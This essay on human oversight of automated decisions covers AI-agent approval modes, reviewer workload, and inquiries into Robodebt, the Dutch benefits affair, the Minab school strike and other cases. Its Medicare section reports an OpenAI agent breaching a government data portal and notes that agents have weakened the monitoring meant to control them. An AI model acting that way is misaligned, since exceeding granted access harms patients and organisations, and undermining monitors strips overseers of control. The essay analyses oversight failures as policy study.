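Since August 2026, the default for most of Anthropic's individual and team subscribers has been "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic defends the change partly with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The company was arguing for its own product, and people who chose auto mode before it became the default may have differed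 from those who didn't.

Users can switch back, and Anthropic still recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But many people never change a default, so the provider's choice of starting mode may have more effect on how much humans check than any individual user's diligence.

### How much an overseer can check

These studies mostly don't report how long an overseer spends on each decision, which would be the most useful figure for judging her job. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that hotline workers had time to inspect the records, but not how many minutes they spent on a call. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

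Yu and colleagues measured the time between an agent proposing a change and a person reviewing it. The median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attributed mainly to a growing queue. But their data do not establish that agents overloaded the reviewers. Half of the reviewers handled 17 or fewer of the agents' changes in seven months, and the study did not count their other work.

Each instruction to Claude Code leads on average to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take roughly ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, although a few long turns raise the average output. A person who read everything would often spend much longer checking the work than the agent spent doing it, and few people would use an agent if they had to do that.

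The number of decisions an overseer has to make matters as well as the time allowed for each. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An employer who gives overseers unlimited time could still lose most of the benefit by asking them too often.

Fewer checks need not worsen results if someone decides which checks to drop and measures the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women that compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it, and cancers found between screenings were no more common. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

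Overseers also need the power to refuse. Hotline workers could close a marked case only with a supervisor's approval, yet they closed about a third of such cases. Users of Claude Code can refuse any action with a keystroke but rarely do. The number of refusals therefore does not show how much power people have or whether they are using it well.

An employer can work out how long a reviewer will have for each file before assigning anyone to the job. A reviewer with six hours a day and 300 files has 72 seconds for each, before subtracting breaks. If opening the relevant record takes a minute, she can't do what the hotline workers did. An employer that already tests her with known errors can also tell that she has too many files if she catches a smaller share of those errors at the end of a shift than at the start.

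## Inquiries into systems that caused harm

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the welfare department raised hundreds of thousands of debts, many without any employee looking at the person's file. Unlike experiments, official inquiries into such failures can establish what an organisation assessed beforehand, who could have stopped the system, which warnings people missed, and who answered for the harm.

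### Robodebt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services used to compare the income people reported with annual figures from the tax office. When the two didn't match, an employee usually investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Recipients had to prove that figure wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old, or they received a demand for repayment.

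Suppose a student earns A$15,600 in the half of the year when she has a job, and nothing in the other half, when she is on benefits. The software averages this to A$600 a fortnight for the whole year. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits and owes A$3,250, when she actually owes nothing.

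The system used simple income averaging, not machine learning. Any clerk could have done the calculation by hand and seen why it was wrong. Software made it cheap enough to increase reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the royal commission into the scheme. Her *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) calls the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In late 2014, before it began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 omitted this advice and indicated that no change in the law was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal position had apparently changed. Morrison rejects this finding.

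The warnings continued once the scheme was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers that it was producing false debts. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. The government kept averaging but did not appeal Carney's decisions to a higher, more public court. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

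Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving the first settlement. The royal commission into the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The two settlements total about A$1,350 for each person affected, before legal costs.

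Individuals have faced much lighter consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had together breached the code of conduct 97 times. It could no longer discipline those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

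Robodebt matters for human command because its technology was so simple that nobody could blame an opaque model. People with the authority to refuse the scheme went ahead despite legal advice against it, then kept it running against further advice. A law that covers only AI might not have helped. The preamble to the EU AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. Canada's directive applies to automated decisions however the software makes them, so it would have covered the scheme.

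### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Politicians had demanded a crackdown that year after news that a Bulgarian gang had fraudulently claimed Dutch benefits.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International added that the official who examined a high-scoring application received no information about why it had scored highly. The human in the loop therefore lacked the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary.

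A repayment rule made being flagged disastrous for parents. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If a mother had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share, the tax administration reclaimed the whole €10,000. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee's report, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the tax administration, parliament for passing a harsh law, and the administrative courts for upholding the harshest reading of it. The country's highest administrative court did not abandon that reading until October 2019.

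The algorithm was therefore only part of the cause. In one operation in 2014, officials stopped the benefits of around 300 families without needing a risk score, because they suspected the agency that arranged the families' childcare. A model that ignored nationality would have selected parents for suspicion more fairly, but those it flagged would still have faced financial ruin over a missing receipt.

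The tax administration was slow to assess its own tools. It also kept a blacklist of about 270,000 people whom it associated with fraud. When it finally began a data protection assessment of that list, it waited more than a year before consulting its own privacy officer, according to the Data Protection Authority. Warnings about the benefit itself came earlier. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, wrote in an internal memo that it had wronged the parents in the 2014 operation and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. The National Ombudsman called for compensation that August, also without success. (In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensating the victims.)

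Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025 about 69,000 had applied for redress, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum payments total over €1.2 billion. Many parents lost far more than €30,000 and have waited years for their full losses to be assessed.

The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The Data Protection Authority fined it €2.75 million over the use of nationality and €3.7 million over the blacklist, but the money stayed within the state. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), warned that the same thing could happen again.

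### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

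American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in those first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which lets officers view intelligence and plan strikes in a single program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how the software reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

The accounts agree that the basic mistake was an outdated record. US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard because the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed walls separating the school from the compound, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. At least some intelligence analysts noticed. But nobody entered the change in the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*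 (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's investigation.

Accounts disagree about how much the software contributed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which probably resulted from a common human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Reviewers who had outdated information and didn't compare old satellite images with new ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

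In September, Bloomberg's sources attributed a larger role to AI, listing outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* recounts that Bloomberg also listed deep cuts to the teams that work to protect civilians. Palantir denies that its product failed and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

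Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The New York Times reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. It is hard for a provider to assess the risk of a customer's use of its model if it cannot find out how the customer used it.

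Palantir could be right that Maven processed the data correctly, and Maven could still have contributed to the school strike, because software that turns a database entry into a proposed strike within minutes leaves less time for anyone to question the entry. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, the software displayed a correct warning but allowed users to proceed. Its designers could instead have blocked any target with old intelligence until someone had looked at a recent image.

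Speed may also matter less than it seems, because the record had been wrong for years. Officers who spent a whole day reading it would still have read that the site was military. A slower process would have helped only if officers had used the time to get new information. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had an optional vetting process, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for this target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

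Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, and it would largely satisfy a policy that requires only human judgement over the use of force. But it doesn't address the point made by Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each strike package.

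The public still cannot check most of this. By mid-March the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers, according to Egypt Independent. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, though it had been nearly finished for months. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released it.

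No one has publicly answered for the strike either. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence while the military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility. Software that compares this month's satellite images with those from five years ago could do the check that people seem to have skipped in Minab. But it would do little good if it took its description of each site from the same outdated database, or if officers could dismiss its alerts as easily as the earlier ones.

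Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. That duty falls on those who plan and approve an attack, whatever software they use. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the last officer to click risks taking the blame that belongs to people who left the database uncorrected or cut the civilian-protection teams.

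### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, US military intelligence received a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship, four sources told CNN in a story quoted by Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials discovered the error shortly before forces were due to board, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

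Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, points out that a person wrote the analysis but based it on false claims from an AI model. Once the report had a human analyst's name on it, the people who received it may not have known that part of it came from a chatbot, in which case they would have had no reason to be wary of automation bias. Requiring a human to approve each operation gives little protection against this, because the error entered several steps earlier. A better rule would require analysts to mark every claim that rests on a model's output and trace it to an original source before passing it on.

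This is the only one of these cases in which someone caught the mistake before it did serious harm. CNN's story, which did not appear until 18 September, leaves unclear whether a routine check or a lucky question exposed the error. The difference matters because the military can probably rely on a routine check again.

### The Medicare data portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the Information Age article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Agents have also weakened the monitoring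 meant to control them.

Unlike the organisations in the other cases, the agency behind the Medicare portal had not chosen the system that caused the breach, so it could not assess the agent beforehand, supervise it or switch it off. Its only defences were the portal's security and a prompt warning from OpenAI, but the warning took about three months. Until then, officials could not check whether anyone's records had leaked, tell the patients or close whatever gap the agent had used.

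The delay in telling the affected organisations is more worrying than the damage. Most rules on human oversight give powers to the provider and the deployer, on the assumption that harm will reach people through one of them. But an agent that can act on the open internet can harm organisations that have no contract with either. These organisations need a right to hear about an incident within days, and governments need a way to ensure that they are told.

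### Where a person could have stopped it

The cases differ in who stood closest to the harmful decision and in what that person could have done about it.

| Case | Who was nearest the decision | Why that person didn't prevent the harm | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Often nobody, until the letter had gone out | The scheme had removed the check | Refusing to run it without a change in the law |
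| Dutch benefits | An official examining a flagged application | The official didn't know the reason for the flag and had to apply a harsh rule | Changing the repayment rule and leaving nationality out of the model |
| Minab | Probably an officer approving the strike | The database described the school as a military site | Correcting the database, or blocking targets with old intelligence |
| Chinese ship | An analyst, then the officials planning the boarding | Somebody did prevent it, at a late stage | Tracing the chatbot's claims to a source before the report went out |
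| Medicare portal | Apparently nobody | No person approved the breach | Tighter limits on the agent, and a warning within days |

Human review would have helped most in the case of Robodebt. The department's staff had checked income discrepancies for years, and one phone call to an employer could expose a false debt. But the expected savings came largely from dropping those checks, so deciding to keep them would in effect have meant deciding not to deploy the scheme.

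People were in the loop in both the Dutch affair and Minab, and adding more would have achieved little. A second tax official would have applied the same repayment rule, and a second officer would have read the same database. Others in the same organisation had the facts that mattered (a lawyer in the Dutch affair, image analysts in Minab), but there was no way for those facts to reach someone who had to act on them. The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught wrong scores because they could open the records themselves, and an officer with a few minutes per target lacks that kind of access.

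The failure to use command is clearest in the two welfare cases, where ministers and senior officials could have stopped the systems on any day for years and had been told why they should. They had no incentive to listen, because Robodebt was expected to save money, the Dutch crackdown was meant to be tough on fraud, and the people harmed were poor and had little influence. Green's institutional oversight would have helped, because a department that had to justify its system publicly before using it would have found it harder to leave out its own lawyers' advice.

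None of these cases fits the responsibility gap that Matthias described. In both welfare cases, people foresaw the harm and wrote it down. Responsibility was hard to assign because it was spread over ministers, managers, lawyers, judges and members of parliament, each of whom could blame someone else. Inquiries can sort this out, but Australia took until 2023 to establish who had known what in 2014. The Medicare breach comes closer if nobody at OpenAI could have predicted what the agent would do, but people still chose how much access to give it and how long to wait before telling the government.

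### What case reports leave out

Inquiries usually begin because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often oversight works. Suppose 100 agencies each run a system that would cause serious harm if nobody intervened. If overseers stop 90 of them in time, there will be ten scandals, and the inquiry into each will conclude that oversight failed. If they stop only 50, there will be 50 scandals, and each inquiry will reach the same conclusion. A reader could not tell from any one inquiry whether overseers had stopped 90 systems or 50.

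Averted harm leaves few records. When a caseworker cancels a wrong flag, the log gains at most one line, and the family never learns that it was nearly investigated. The incident with the Chinese ship became public only because people talked to CNN. Amsterdam's Smart Check is better documented than most systems that governments have withdrawn. Many other bad proposals were presumably rejected in meetings, and no inquiry will count those rejections as successes.

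NASA runs a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses, usually without fear of punishment for honest mistakes. A similar system for AI would collect cases in which an overseer stopped something harmful, and how they did it, giving investigators some successes to compare with the failures. It would still miss errors that nobody noticed, and people who want to look vigilant might report too much.

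Hindsight also distorts case reports. The alerts about old intelligence look damning now that we know which target was a school. But if the platform showed the same alert for hundreds of other sites, most of them military, officers may have learned to dismiss it without checking, as programmers do with an AI agent's permission requests. This would not excuse them, but would call for a different remedy. To find out, investigators would need to know how many alerts the platform showed and what share turned out to matter, and no public account of Minab includes either figure.

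A case report also rarely shows what would have happened without the system. In 1988, long before such software existed, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". In his view, AI that copies the existing process can speed up that kind of error, and nobody can know whether the tools make things better or worse unless the military assesses the effects of its strikes afterwards.

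The quality of an inquiry depends on who conducts it. Holmes could compel ministers to give evidence under oath and published almost everything except a sealed chapter of referrals. The Pentagon is investigating itself and decides whether and when to share its findings. Most of what is known about Minab comes from officials who spoke anonymously, some of whom may have had an interest in blaming or protecting the software.
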